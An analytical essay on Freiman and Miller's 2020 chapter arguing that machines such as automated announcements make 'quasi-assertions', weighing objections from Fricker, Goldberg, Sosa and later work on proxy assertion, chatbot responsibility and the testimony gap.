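# Freiman and Miller on whether artificial entities can assert

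## The question the chapter asks and the two views it rejects

In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (2020), Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller argue that some machines can make assertions, meaning that they can present something as true, much as a person does when stating a fact. Their standard example is an automated flight announcement. They call such outputs quasi-assertions because they also hold that people and machines differ in important ways.

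Oxford University Press published the chapter on 7 May 2020, on pages 413 to 434 of *The Oxford Handbook of Assertion*. The handbook's editor is Sanford Goldberg, the philosopher whose objections Freiman and Miller answer at greatest length. Freiman was then at Bar-Ilan University, in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people produce scientific knowledge and how their tools contribute to it. Miller was in an information systems department at Zefat Academic College.

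Freiman and Miller had in mind the machines of the years just before 2020. In 2018 Google introduced Duplex, which telephoned restaurants and doctors' offices and made bookings in a natural human voice. Critics soon accused the company of deceiving the people who answered. Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa answered spoken questions, banks made automatic calls about suspicious transactions, and algorithms wrote some news reports. ChatGPT would not be released for another two and a half years. Freiman and Miller thought philosophers had paid these systems little attention, given how often people learn things from them.

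### Assertion, testimony and norms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. A person who says "There is beer in the fridge" normally asserts it. A person who says "Is there a beer in the fridge?" asks about the same state of affairs without claiming anything. A speaker can also use an indicative clause without asserting it. Someone who says "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street" has not claimed that it is raining. So assertion is something a speaker does with a sentence beyond producing it. Everyone agrees that a loudspeaker emits English sentences, but that doesn't settle whether a machine can assert anything.

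The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* defines testimony as the assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience. Philosophers ask how the hearer can come to know something that way. Stephen Wright's doctoral thesis, *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* (2014), opens with ordinary cases. A tourist asks a bystander the way to a landmark and believes the answer. An astronomer notes in a diary that the sky was too cloudy to see on 25 January, and months later a colleague reads the entry and believes it.

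Both practices have epistemic norms, or standards for when it is proper to believe or say something. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) describes a leading proposal for assertion, that you should assert only what you know. Under that rule, a man who tells a stranger that the train leaves at nine when he is only guessing has done something wrong, even if he is right. Freiman and Miller need only the weaker idea that some such norm applies when people tell each other things and that hearers rely on it. They do not commit themselves to the knowledge rule or to any rival.

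Freiman and Miller use "assertion" and "testimony" interchangeably. Among philosophers who specialize in testimony, Elizabeth Fricker treats the words as synonyms for the act of telling, while Jennifer Lackey counts testimony as one class of assertions. They reason that this difference can be set aside, since all sides agree that whatever can testify can assert. That is enough for their positive case, because a machine that testifies would thereby assert. But if Lackey is right, an argument that machines cannot testify leaves open whether they can assert, so some of the objections Freiman and Miller discuss may prove less than they seem to.

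### Fricker's "fake testimony"

The standard view among epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, is that only persons testify. Wright, whom Freiman and Miller quote, defends this view on the grounds that speakers know things and instruments do not, so a hearer can coherently take attitudes towards a speaker that make no sense towards a gauge. Fricker classes thermometers and fuel gauges with tree rings, as things that indicate something without testifying to it.

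In *How to Make Invidious Distinctions Amongst Reliable Testifiers* (2015), Fricker describes testimony as an intentional act in which a speaker offers her word to an audience. A hearer who takes that word is committed to holding that the speaker knows what she states. A speaker can properly offer her word only on what she knows, and a hearer can get knowledge by taking her word only if she has that knowledge.

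Station announcements fit this view badly, as Fricker admits. She calls them "fake testimony", which "sound like a live human voice making statements, but are no such thing". Yet she also considers a traveller who hears departure times over an airport loudspeaker, then learns that no human is speaking. On Fricker's own account, this discovery does not undermine the traveller's basis for belief, because the apparent speech act relays what is known.

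Suppose a scheduling system works out from track sensors that a train will be twelve minutes late, and the loudspeaker announces the delay before any employee has looked at a screen. Passengers can learn from the announcement that the train will be late, though no person knew this before they did. Fricker could answer that they infer it from the railway's general dependability rather than taking anybody's word for it. That answer is consistent, but it sharply separates two cases that feel the same to passengers, who respond to the recorded voice as they would to a clerk at the microphone. If the distinction is real, somebody ought to explain what it consists in. Freiman and Miller complain that Fricker raises the case in a parenthesis, returns to it briefly at the end of the paper, and treats it as a minor nuisance.

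Freiman and Miller examine and reject two views that address whether artificial entities can assert by denying any deep difference between people and machines. The views come from very different academic fields.

### Latour's symmetry principle

Bruno Latour, a French sociologist of science, thought that modern people sort the world into human and nonhuman, natural and artificial, and then overlook the things that fit neither category, which he called hybrids. An automated announcement is a good example. Freiman and Miller observe that Fricker, in the parenthesis, treats hybrids in just the way Latour complained of.

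Latour's remedy was the symmetry principle, under which a researcher should draw no principled distinction in advance between intentional human action and the causal workings of material things. In his examples, a sociologist records that a police officer slows down traffic but misses the speed bump that does the same job. The sociologist also treats a doorman who stops working as being on strike, but regards an automatic door closer that stops working as broken and leaves it out of the account. Latour extended the principle to knowledge, writing of the "testimony" of laboratory objects, which are "incapable of will and bias but capable of showing, signing, writing" on instruments in front of witnesses. He judged them more reliable than people for that reason.

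Critics accused Latour of treating objects as if they were people. Latour replied that people make these objects, that the objects take over people's tasks, and that they shape what people do in turn. He thought the bias lay with those who insisted on distinguishing people from objects. Harry Collins and Martin Kusch tried to give that distinction a principled basis. They separated actions that a person can carry out through many different behaviours, such as paying by cash or by cheque, from actions that come down to a single kind of movement, such as swinging a golf club. In 1998 they argued that machines can perform only the second kind. Freiman and Miller answer that newer technology puts this in doubt, and Duplex does seem to count against the claim, since it could pursue one booking through differently worded conversations. In a later paper, Collins argued instead that the difference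 is that only humans live inside language communities, where knowledge is made.

Freiman and Miller base their verdict on a reading by Edwin Sayes, who defends Latour's approach but accepts only a weak form of the claim that nonhumans are full-blown actors. On that reading, an artefact "acts" if it does something on its own that helps to explain an outcome. Speed bumps and many other things easily meet this condition, but meeting it gives no reason to call an instrument's output testimony. A thermometer can help to explain what a doctor believes without telling the doctor anything. Freiman and Miller therefore keep the principle as advice about method (look at what the devices are doing) and drop it as a philosophical thesis. They dismiss the strong version more than they refute it. They report other people's objections, rebut one of those objections themselves, and conclude that they cannot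 see what anyone would gain from the strong version. That is probably enough, since the thesis's own defenders have weakened it.

### Sosa's reliable regularities

Ernest Sosa, an analytic philosopher, also puts instruments and witnesses on a similar level in his 2006 essay "Knowledge: Instrumental and Testimonial". While Latour gave instruments the standing of witnesses, Sosa, as Freiman and Miller read the essay, treats witnesses as a kind of instrument.

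Sosa is an externalist about knowledge. He holds, roughly, that a belief is knowledge because of how it is connected to the facts, even if it doesn't look well supported to the believer. People get knowledge from satellite navigation, phones and computer terminals with hardly any idea of how they work, because the devices are reliable. For Sosa, testimony works in a similar way. Language is itself an instrument, with the speaker at one end and the hearer at the other, and utterances indicate facts with a law-like regularity. So whether an output is an assertion or a dial reading makes little difference to the knowledge it gives.

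Freiman and Miller's first reply is about human speakers, who say many false things. If hearers get knowledge from testimony because it is generally reliable, and it is not generally reliable, then they get no knowledge from it. Almost everyone, including Sosa, wants to avoid that conclusion.

Their second reply is that Sosa relies on the idea of a perfectly reliable instrument, and no such instrument exists. Their main evidence comes from Eran Tal's 2014 study of how the International Bureau of Weights and Measures produces standard time. The second is defined as exactly 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation that corresponds to a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom. This definition assumes conditions that no laboratory can provide, such as an atom at rest at absolute zero. Every atomic clock therefore approximates the definition in a different way, and the clocks drift apart.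 The Bureau takes a weighted average of them. When a clock strays too far, staff recalibrate it using theory about what might have gone wrong, and they adjust the weights from time to time so that no single clock dominates the average.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, clock B reads 4 nanoseconds behind clock A, and clock C reads 6 behind A. If A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their average is (0.3 × 4) + (0.2 × 6) = 2.4 nanoseconds behind A, so the official finding is that A runs 2.4 nanoseconds fast. With equal weights, A would be about 3.3 nanoseconds fast. Nobody can check A directly against the true second, because clocks like these are the only access anyone has to it. How wrong A is therefore depends in part on human judgements about how much weight each clock should get.

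Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer, *Inventing Temperature* (2004), follows the same pattern. Early thermometers used different liquids. Makers could get a water thermometer and a mercury thermometer to agree at 0 and 100 degrees Celsius, but the two would still give different readings in a lukewarm bath. Scientists had no trusted third thermometer to check them against. They adjusted the instruments towards agreement, guided by theory about the likely sources of error, picked the ones they judged best, and used those as the standard for the next generation. Chang calls this procedure epistemic iteration. Accuracy improved over time even though no instrument served as a fixed foundation for the others.

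### Whether the reply is fair to Sosa

The first reply, which appeals to false testimony, does not refute Sosa's claim. Freiman and Miller quote Sosa as holding that an utterance would not easily deliver that the speaker thinks or says something unless the speaker really does think or say it. *The Nature of Testimonial Justification* quotes more of the passage, in which Sosa is discussing how hearers know what a speaker thinks and explicitly assumes that the speaker is sincere and competent in the language. Someone who sincerely but wrongly says that the bank opens on Sundays still reveals what he thinks, so false testimony is not a counterexample.

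Sosa does need a further step, from "she thinks the bank is open" to "the bank is open", and the amount of falsehood in circulation matters to that step. The obvious repair is to restrict the claim to reliable speakers. His definition for instruments, quoted in Grindrod's *Computational Beliefs* (2019), already has this form. It says that an instrument is reliable about a given field only if it is "so constituted and situated" that it would seldom give a false result there. A broken thermometer in a drawer does not stop us from getting knowledge from a working one, and likewise a village liar need not stop us from getting knowledge from a careful pharmacist. Lackey's *Reliability and Knowledge in the Epistemology of Testimony* (2015), a reply to Fricker, similarly argues that the theory of testimony should focus on the speaker's reliability. With the claim restricted to reliable speakers,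 the sceptical conclusion no longer follows.

The restriction may exclude too much if reliability is tested strictly. Fricker's *Knowing Full Well from Testimony?* (2019) describes two kinds of situation in which a hearer's belief could easily have been false and yet seems to count as knowledge. There is also a tension in Sosa's own position, because he sets an easier standard for trusting people than for trusting instruments, even though people lie. According to Faulkner's 2007 review of *The Epistemology of Testimony*, the volume in which the essay appeared, Sosa concludes that testimony, like the senses, gives hearers a default justification for belief. Grindrod notes that Sosa requires a rational basis first for instruments. Freiman and Miller's summary obscures this difference.

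The second reply also goes too far. "Perfectly reliable" is Freiman and Miller's phrase, and Sosa's definition requires only that falsehoods not occur easily. A wristwatch that runs half a second slow will rarely mislead anyone about what minute it is. Freiman and Miller add that even if a perfect clock existed, nobody could tell it from other excellent clocks. They compare it to the one real barn in a county full of barn façades. In that stock example, a passing driver correctly believes that the building is a barn but, on the usual verdict, does not know it. The comparison seems weak, because a driver who takes the next building for a barn is flatly wrong, whereas someone who consults another atomic clock is off by an amount that matters to almost nobody.

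Calibration doesn't count against Sosa's definition either. An instrument has to become "so constituted and situated" somehow, so a defender of Sosa could fully accept both Tal's and Chang's histories of how that happens.

They do undermine a different idea, that an instrument's reliability is a brute fact, like the regularity with which a tree adds a ring each year without human upkeep. A thermometer stays reliable because people design it, check it against other thermometers and repair it, and because its users handle it properly. A father who takes his daughter's temperature just after she has drunk hot tea will get a wrong reading from a sound thermometer through his own fault.

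Freiman and Miller retain the idea that an instrument's output depends on norms that its makers and users follow, which they regard as a distinct kind of norm. To the extent that these norms resemble those governing what people tell each other, they think one account might cover both human and machine assertion. Goldberg now agrees that the norms of instrument makers bear on what users may justifiably believe, but he still denies that an instrument's reading is testimony.

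## Who is responsible for what a machine says

Goldberg's reasons for that denial have changed over the years. In 2012 he held that a source can testify only if it can be criticized as irrational or careless in how it processes information. He thought instruments, like trees, process information in a sense but can't be rational or irrational, or careful or careless, about it.

The point matters to hearers because a speaker's conduct affects how well supported the hearer's beliefs are. Suppose Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says that it is. If she has just walked past and seen people going in, his belief has good support. If she is guessing, it has poor support, even if Sam can't tell the difference. Goldberg thought that nothing like this happens with a thermometer. He wrote in 2013 that relying on one "is only as epistemically good as your own grounds for so relying",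 such as its track record or your reasons for trusting the manufacturer.

Billy Wheeler, who defends the idea that robots can testify, replied with a story about a stolen diamond. Jim, a professional burglar, sells the diamond to Jill, a trader who asks no questions. Jim is guilty of theft and Jill of trading in stolen goods, but if Jim had tricked her into thinking the sale was legitimate, she might be guilty of nothing. The diamond stands for a true belief, Jim for the speaker and Jill for the hearer. Wheeler concludes that speakers are subject to norms of assertion and hearers to norms of belief, and that only the norms of belief determine whether a hearer's belief is justified. If so, it makes no difference to that justification that a thermometer is subject to no norms.

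But the story can also be used against him. Jill doesn't inherit Jim's guilt, but she doesn't own the diamond either, because under the usual common-law rule a thief cannot pass on ownership, even to an honest buyer. Goldberg could say that justification is more like ownership than like guilt. Sam is not to blame for Penny's guess, but the belief he got from her is still worse because of it.

Freiman and Miller report Wheeler's argument without quite adopting it. They also point to the people who make and maintain instruments, who can be careless in calibrating a thermometer, for example. Goldberg's concession about makers, in a 2017 paper, was limited, because he thought the norms that apply to them bear only indirectly on whether a user's belief is justified. Freiman and Miller conclude that there is no basis for a principled line between people and instruments. That seems too quick, because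 one could just as well infer that the careful or careless person behind the reading is the one who testifies, using the thermometer to do it. Several later philosophers have drawn roughly that conclusion about talking machines.

Goldberg fell back on the argument that Penny and a thermometer work by different processes. Penny's answer comes from her perception and memory, psychological processes that can justify a hearer's belief when they are reliable, whereas a thermometer's reading comes from merely causal ones. Freiman and Miller call this question-begging, because the dispute is about whether something without a psychology can testify. They also invoke the parity principle of Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998), which holds that if part of the world does something we would readily call cognitive if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the cognitive process. In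 Clark and Chalmers's best-known example, a man with Alzheimer's disease writes down addresses in a notebook, which serves as his memory.

The complaint about question-begging is fair, but the parity principle seems like the wrong principle to apply. The notebook counts as part of the man's own mind, not as someone who tells him things. Applying the principle to Sam's thermometer would make it part of Sam's thinking, and reading it would be closer to remembering than to taking someone's word. Freiman and Miller do better when they return to the thermometer's makers. The makers' sound thinking produces reliable thermometers, much as Penny's produces reliable answers, so if her thinking can justify Sam's belief, perhaps theirs can too.

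Goldberg's response, which Freiman and Miller credit to him in a note, is the best version of his objection. Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer reads 38.2°C. The makers vouched for the thermometer's general reliability, but they have never heard of Sam's daughter and never thought or claimed that her temperature was 38.2°C. Only Sam is responsible for that particular belief. By contrast, when Penny tells him that the clinic is open, she vouches for exactly that, and he can complain to her if he finds it shut.

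### The constable's messengers

Freiman and Miller answer with a story inspired by Ephraim Kishon's film *The Policeman* (1971). Constable Azoulay, out on patrol, asks a paperboy how his wife Betty is. The boy runs to a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to Betty's neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Betty shouts back that she's fine, and her answer returns the same way until the paperboy tells the constable. If Azoulay objects that she was ill in bed that morning, the boy can properly reply that he doesn't know and is only passing on what he heard. The messengers are responsible only for passing the message on accurately. Freiman and Miller argue that a person can therefore testify without vouching for the content, so Goldberg's test fails to separate testimony from instrument readings.

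The messengers can disclaim the content of Betty's message because she has taken responsibility for it, but nobody plays her part in producing a reading of 38.2°C. Betty knows how she is and vouches for it, and if she was lying to spare her husband worry, he knows whom to blame. Freiman and Miller also need the paperboy to be testifying himself, but one could say instead that he delivers Betty's testimony, as a postman delivers a letter. They write that the messengers "function as mere information transmission instruments", and a follower of Goldberg could agree.

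The story does force Goldberg to weaken his requirement. He can require only that someone along the line vouch for the content, not that every speaker do so. Some automated announcements meet this weaker requirement. When an airline employee types in a gate change and a synthetic voice reads it out, the employee vouches for the content, as Betty does, and the loudspeaker only relays it, like the paperboy. An announcement of a train delay that no employee yet knows about does not meet the requirement.

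Freiman and Miller's remaining reply is that people do hold instruments to norms. We think a new thermometer should work, but we don't think the sun or the moon should do anything. Miller and Isaac Record had already analysed search autocomplete, the feature that suggests how to finish a query, as a form of testimony, and had drawn up principles for doing it responsibly. They concluded that responsible autocomplete needs some human judgement. Freiman and Miller respond that with a different technology, or different standards, a machine might comply on its own. That may be so, but a kettle also complies with standards, and nobody holds it responsible for what it does. Freiman and Miller grant that we don't praise or blame mere instruments. Their point separates thermometers from tree rings, a distinction Goldberg had largely conceded by 2017, but it doesn't put thermometers in the same category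 as Penny.

### Whether anyone stands behind a chatbot

Freiman returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT, in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (2024). The paper describes Helen, a virtual assistant that could tell a user how many doses of Covid vaccine people had received worldwide (2,414,347,324 as of 21 June 2021). Nobody had thought of the sentence Helen used to report this or decided to send it to the user. But the figure came from a World Health Organization dashboard, so an organisation had vouched for the number, though not for the sentence.

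A large language model, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, often gives answers that no person wrote or vouched for. It composes them from patterns it has learned from a vast amount of text by many people. If the chatbot looks up the clinic's web page and repeats the opening hours, someone at the clinic is in Betty's position, but there is probably no such person if it produces the hours from its training alone.

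The company that runs a chatbot could take responsibility for what it says, but may not want to. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), OpenAI argued in a Georgia defamation case that it was not responsible for its chatbot's statements. The paper argues that because the law does not recognize chatbots as speakers, either the company or the user must be responsible for the harm a chatbot's words cause.

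Freiman's own answer uses an idea from Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 1996 about the problem of "many hands". When many people contribute to a mishap, its most visible causes are often far from where the decisions were made, and the usual conditions for blaming somebody don't hold. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells Sam that the clinic is open. Several parties contributed to the mistake without telling Sam that the clinic was open: the clinic had left old hours on its website, engineers chose the training data, paid raters preferred confident answers, the company released the product, and Sam didn't ring to check.

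Freiman holds that we cannot, in principle, hold the chatbot itself responsible and should instead assess the people and institutions behind it. He leaves the question of how they share responsibility to future work. His position builds on the chapter's remarks about makers and maintainers and does not contradict the claim that machines produce something like testimony. But it concedes more to Goldberg than the chapter did. Freiman and Miller said that instruments are open to normative assessment in a limited sense, while Freiman now says that such assessment cannot apply directly to artefacts, and his newer concept of AI-testimony does not require it.

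### Speaking on someone else's behalf

If people are always responsible for what a machine says, perhaps they are also the ones asserting it, as Philip Nickel suggested in 2013. He compared a talking machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour and is responsible for what she says there. Nickel thought it absurd to hold a computer accountable for its assertions or promises. He wrote that responsibility lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all".

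Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, worked out this idea, now known as proxy assertion, in more detail. They start with a tax official who writes to demand $198 from a Missouri taxpayer who owed $1,432 but paid only $1,234. The state has authorised the official to speak for it, and its tax rules already commit it to demanding that sum. This is enough for the official to assert on the state's behalf, without the elaborate intentions towards the reader that philosophers usually require for assertion.

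Green and Michel then replace the official with imaginary machines. One, called Traffic I, catches a driver doing 100 km/h in an 80 km/h zone and automatically posts a €50 fine. They doubt that Traffic I asserts anything, because it doesn't represent to itself a state of the world that it is trying to bring about. Another, RobotCop, is a patrol robot that questions drivers, takes account of their answers and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to €20. They think RobotCop can assert, as a proxy for the police department that deploys it.

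Freiman and Miller's favourite example, an automated flight announcement, very likely fails this standard because it is much closer to Traffic I than to RobotCop, so the two accounts contradict each other here. Green and Michel also accuse Freiman and Miller of begging the question against anyone who doubts that machines have intentions, by assuming that an output which functions as an assertion is one. Chirag Arora's 2024 version of the proxy view is less demanding. It counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions, as Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots*. Arora therefore agrees with Freiman and Miller that a simple machine's output can involve an assertion, but disagrees about whose assertion it is.

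Every version of the proxy view needs a principal, the person or organisation that speaks through the proxy. The girl's principal is her father, and RobotCop's is the police. Williams and Bayne find no clear principal when a student asks a general-purpose chatbot for the capital of Chad. An airline that puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares could plausibly be a principal, because it has set up the chatbot to speak on its behalf. But an AI company has hardly endorsed in advance everything its chatbot might say. The proxy view may therefore be right about the airline but leave out most of what people use chatbots for.

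Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, add a difficulty that affects even the airline. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, whereas a spokesperson with freedom to interpret makes assertions about what the principal believes. To do that, she needs the same kind of understanding and beliefs as any other speaker. A chatbot that composes its own replies seems to be more than a conduit, but if it is a spokesperson, we still have to ask whether it can assert.

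### Having something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn propose two requirements of their own. An asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe the world, and those it deals with must be able to sanction it when it breaks the norms. They think a language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement, while one that developers have further trained to be correct may pass it. The second is harder. As Williams and Bayne set it out, it has three conditions:

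- hearers keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Users can keep track of a chatbot's credibility. Some chatbots may also satisfy the sensitivity condition, because human ratings of their answers shape how they behave. But Butlin and Viebahn see no sense in which losing credibility is bad for a chatbot, because it has no interests. It would probably have to be conscious, or care about something in itself or its surroundings, to have any.

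They defend the demand for interests with an imaginary thermometer. Users press a button when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Its users track its credibility and it responds to their tracking, yet it seems silly to say that they are sanctioning it or that it asserts anything. Williams and Bayne share this intuition but attribute it to the thermometer's inability to defend or explain its readings or do anything else with words. They think the intuition would weaken if someone added those abilities one by one. They also point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense, but a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about her day is doing something close to asserting. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and think chatbots are capable of it too.

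The sanction requirement contradicts the chapter, since an airport loudspeaker cannot be sanctioned. The airport can be, because passengers who miss flights after wrong announcements will stop listening to its announcements. Freiman and Miller could say that this sanction is enough. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that the airport, then, is what asserts. It is hard to see what further fact about loudspeakers would settle the disagreement.

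### The testimony gap

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) opposes the chapter more completely than any other work discussed here. Sparrow and Flenady begin from the "responsibility gap", the worry that when a learning machine causes harm, there may be nobody it would be fair to blame. They then add the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to take on a commitment to defend it with reasons and to act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, doesn't really mean it. If asserting is an act for which the speaker is responsible, and machines can't be responsible for their acts, then machines can't assert. Sparrow and Flenady write that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it.

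Sparrow and Flenady compare a machine to Brandom's parrot, which has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby. But the parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured or that they aren't green, and it has made no claim that anyone could ask it to defend. Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook this about machines because someone has nearly always vouched for the machine beforehand. They suggest that the worry about autonomous weapons is partly about testimony, because a system that only gave soldiers lists of targets, which they routinely attacked, would be no less troubling than one that fired by itself.

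"Worthless" is too strong, even by Sparrow and Flenady's own standards. The parrot's squawk is decent evidence of something red, as Brandom allows. Sparrow and Flenady also allow a person to rely on a machine after watching it over time, provided that person takes responsibility for the resulting belief, as Sam could with his thermometer. This brings their view close to Goldberg's 2013 view of thermometers. The gap is much more serious when the person vouching for the machine can't check its output. If someone challenges a doctor about a diagnosis, "the machine said so" gives the doctor an excuse but no justification.

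Sparrow and Flenady would let communities decide who may vouch for which machines, based on criteria such as professional membership and a record of sound judgement. They hold that the gap can only be "plastered over", because a community can always find that it was wrong to rely on a machine. Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a more formal safeguard for machine statements that people use to justify public decisions. Under this proposal, the statements should be backed by warrants that others can challenge, and not by the system's confidence alone.

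Vouching won't help if nobody is in a position to do it. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts the proxy view for today's Siri and Alexa but imagines an "Alexa 2.0" whose manual warns that it will take about a year to learn its owner's habits. The owner tells it to turn on the oven at six, it agrees, and the owner comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault, because the device is still learning. Amazon would have to answer for racist remarks, or for sending socks instead of chocolate, but it is much less clear that Amazon owes anyone an apology because Alexa wrongly said the sun was shining.

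Löhr thinks this gap differs from the one that self-driving cars create. A driver who injures someone answers to the whole community, whereas someone who tells a friend that the bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend in particular to be right. Making a company generally liable for its products still leaves nobody who owes Alexa's owner the truth about the weather. Löhr concludes that either these machines don't speak at all, and we have no words for what they do, or we must broaden the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots. Löhr prefers to broaden it.

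The claim that we would have no words seems exaggerated. Green and Michel already use "verbal signaling" for a machine conveying information in sentences without performing a speech act. Freiman and Miller's term, "quasi-assertion", avoids both sides of the dilemma. A quasi-assertion has to conform to a norm like those that govern testimony, but the machine that produces it isn't accountable to anyone for breaking that norm.

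## The definition of quasi-assertion

Freiman and Miller reach their definition by dropping requirements that other philosophers place on speakers, beginning with belief. Jennifer Lackey describes a creationist schoolteacher who teaches evolution well because that is her job. Her pupils learn about evolution from her, although she doesn't believe what she tells them. Lackey still holds that only persons testify, since only persons have intentions, desires and goals. Freiman and Miller report that Wheeler (2020), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, asks why an instrument's lack of beliefs should disqualify it from testifying if the teacher's disbelief doesn't disqualify her.

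An obvious answer is that the teacher intends to inform her class, whereas an instrument has no intentions. Wheeler replies that you can learn from a speaker's testimony even if the speaker doesn't intend to inform you, as when you overhear a stranger on a train telling a friend that the museum is shut on Mondays.

These cases prove less than Wheeler needs. Each removes only one ingredient. The teacher still means to inform somebody, and the stranger still believes what he says, whereas a loudspeaker has neither beliefs nor intentions. Lackey's own definition of testimony helps Wheeler more. As Freiman presents it, a speaker testifies through an act of communication if she reasonably intends to convey some information, or if others reasonably take her to be conveying it. The second alternative seems to let machines in, but Lackey excludes them by requiring the speaker to be a person. A sceptic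 could still deny that a loudspeaker performs an act of communication.

### Whether a machine can be insincere

In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined a machine that gathers information, draws inferences and prints statements. When it registers that it is raining, it prints "It is raining". If it prints something else, a part has broken, since the machine can't be trying to deceive you. Williams thought that asserting involves deciding whether to say what you believe, so he would apply the word "assertion" to this machine only in "heavy scare-quotes".

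In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) agrees that a speaker must be capable of insincerity but thinks that machines can be. Suppose a coffee retailer pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its shops. The system then departs from the norm of truthfulness by design, not through a fault, and Nickel counts that as a kind of insincerity. Freiman and Miller add real examples. An engineer told them that when a call centre's recording says "your call is third in line", the designers may have chosen the number to keep callers waiting patiently. Carmakers design speedometers to show more than the true speed, for safety and liability reasons.

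Wheeler also supports the insincerity condition by arguing that people can trust a speaker, and not merely rely on one, only if they know the speaker could deceive them. Wheeler cites experiments in which people played games with robots and treated the deceptive ones as human players.

Williams could answer that the insincere party is the coffee retailer or the call centre. Even if the navigation system has computed the fastest route, it hasn't decided to hide that route. Nickel partly accepts this, since he doesn't hold the machine itself responsible for what it says.

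Freiman and Miller object instead that the insincerity condition excludes too much. As they read Nickel, the condition rules out simple scripted messages from computers, such as gate announcements. They see no good reason to count an employee's gate announcement as an assertion, but not a computer's, just because the employee can be insincere.

But Nickel's condition requires only that a message could in principle be designed to be insincere. An airline could easily program its loudspeakers to announce boarding fifteen minutes early to get people out of the shops. Nickel does exclude a medicine-cabinet thermometer and a sign that tells each driver "You are our (nth) drive-thru customer", but only because he thinks they contribute too little to the message. In a note, Freiman and Miller accept the insincerity condition if it means only that someone could design the machine to produce falsehoods.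 So their real disagreement with Nickel is over whether the machine must compose its message to some degree, as he requires, or may just fill in a script.

### The clauses

Under Freiman and Miller's definition, a machine's output is a quasi-assertion in a given context of use if and only if it meets these conditions:

- the output is linguistic;
- the machine's makers designed and built it to produce the output in a way that people experience as sufficiently like testimony;
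- the output conforms to an epistemic norm that derives from, or is sufficiently similar to, the norm for human testimony in the same context.

The reference to design excludes accidents, such as a crack in a windscreen that happens to spell "STOP". It also explains why resemblance matters. Designers need users to understand an output, such as "Flight 212 is now boarding at gate 14", and to know how far to believe it. The easiest way is to make the output look or sound like a person telling them something, because users already know what to expect from that.

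Freiman and Miller take the idea of resemblance from Galit Wellner, who argued in 2014 that a smartphone screen is a "quasi-face". Wellner starts from two of the ways the philosopher Don Ihde says people relate to technology. They interpret some devices, as scientists interpret instrument readings to work out the age of an ancient body. They deal with other devices as if they were another person, as when they play chess against a computer or use a cash machine. People relate to smartphones in both ways. For Emmanuel Levinas, the face is where we recognize another mind, and Wellner thinks the screen is like a face in four respects. It hides an interior (its software), it is a point of contact, it works through language, and it has extensions such as a keypad, as a face has hands. Unlike a human face, the screen doesn't necessarily demand an ethical response.

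Freiman and Miller conclude more generally that at least some machines that people relate to in both ways can assert. This fits Siri much better than an airport loudspeaker, which passengers can't question or interrupt. But their definition is looser than Wellner's argument because it requires only that the output resemble testimony, so a machine with nothing like a face can satisfy it.

An automated airport announcement easily meets the definition. It uses the medium and phrasing that an employee would use, and passengers expect it to be right much as they would if an employee were speaking. A digital timestamp on a photograph is a harder case, since it is just a row of numerals. Freiman and Miller include it because viewers immediately take it as the date of the picture, as if a person had told them when the picture was taken. Presumably it resembles written testimony, such as a date pencilled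 on the back of a print.

An ECG graph is not a quasi-assertion, because a trace of the heart's electrical activity isn't linguistic. The same is true of photographs, MRI scans and ultrasound images. But many ECG machines also print a line such as "normal sinus rhythm" above the trace, and that line could be a quasi-assertion even though the machine derives it from the same signals.

A measurement that somebody has to interpret isn't a quasi-assertion either. But Freiman and Miller allow that a reading may qualify when users can read off the result without knowing how the device produced it. So Sam's thermometer may quasi-assert that his daughter's temperature is 38.2°C, if it has a digital display. Nickel would exclude a thermometer even if it spelled out the whole sentence in tiny letters. Freiman and Miller think that settling such cases takes empirical research into how people experience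 the output, what norms govern the instrument's use and how users come to depend on it.

### Meeting a norm and being subject to one

The phrase "in conformity with an epistemic norm" could mean that the output meets the norm or only that the norm applies to it. Suppose the call centre tells the ninth caller in the queue that she is third. This message breaks any plausible norm for telling people things, so it is a quasi-assertion, though a bad one, only on the second reading.

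Although the word "conformity" suggests that the output must meet the norm, almost everything else in the chapter suggests that the norm need only apply to it. Freiman and Miller write that their condition "holds the output to" the relevant norms, and we can hold liars to a norm they break. They count timestamps as quasi-testimony while remarking that viewers know a timestamp can be false. An insincere assertion is also still an assertion, and they offer the queue message as an example of machine insincerity.

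Requiring the output to meet the norm would also have an odd result. A clerk who announces the wrong gate by mistake still asserts something false, but if the norm is to say only what is true, a computer that announces the wrong gate because of a typing error would quasi-assert nothing. Freiman and Miller should have written that the output is subject to the norm.

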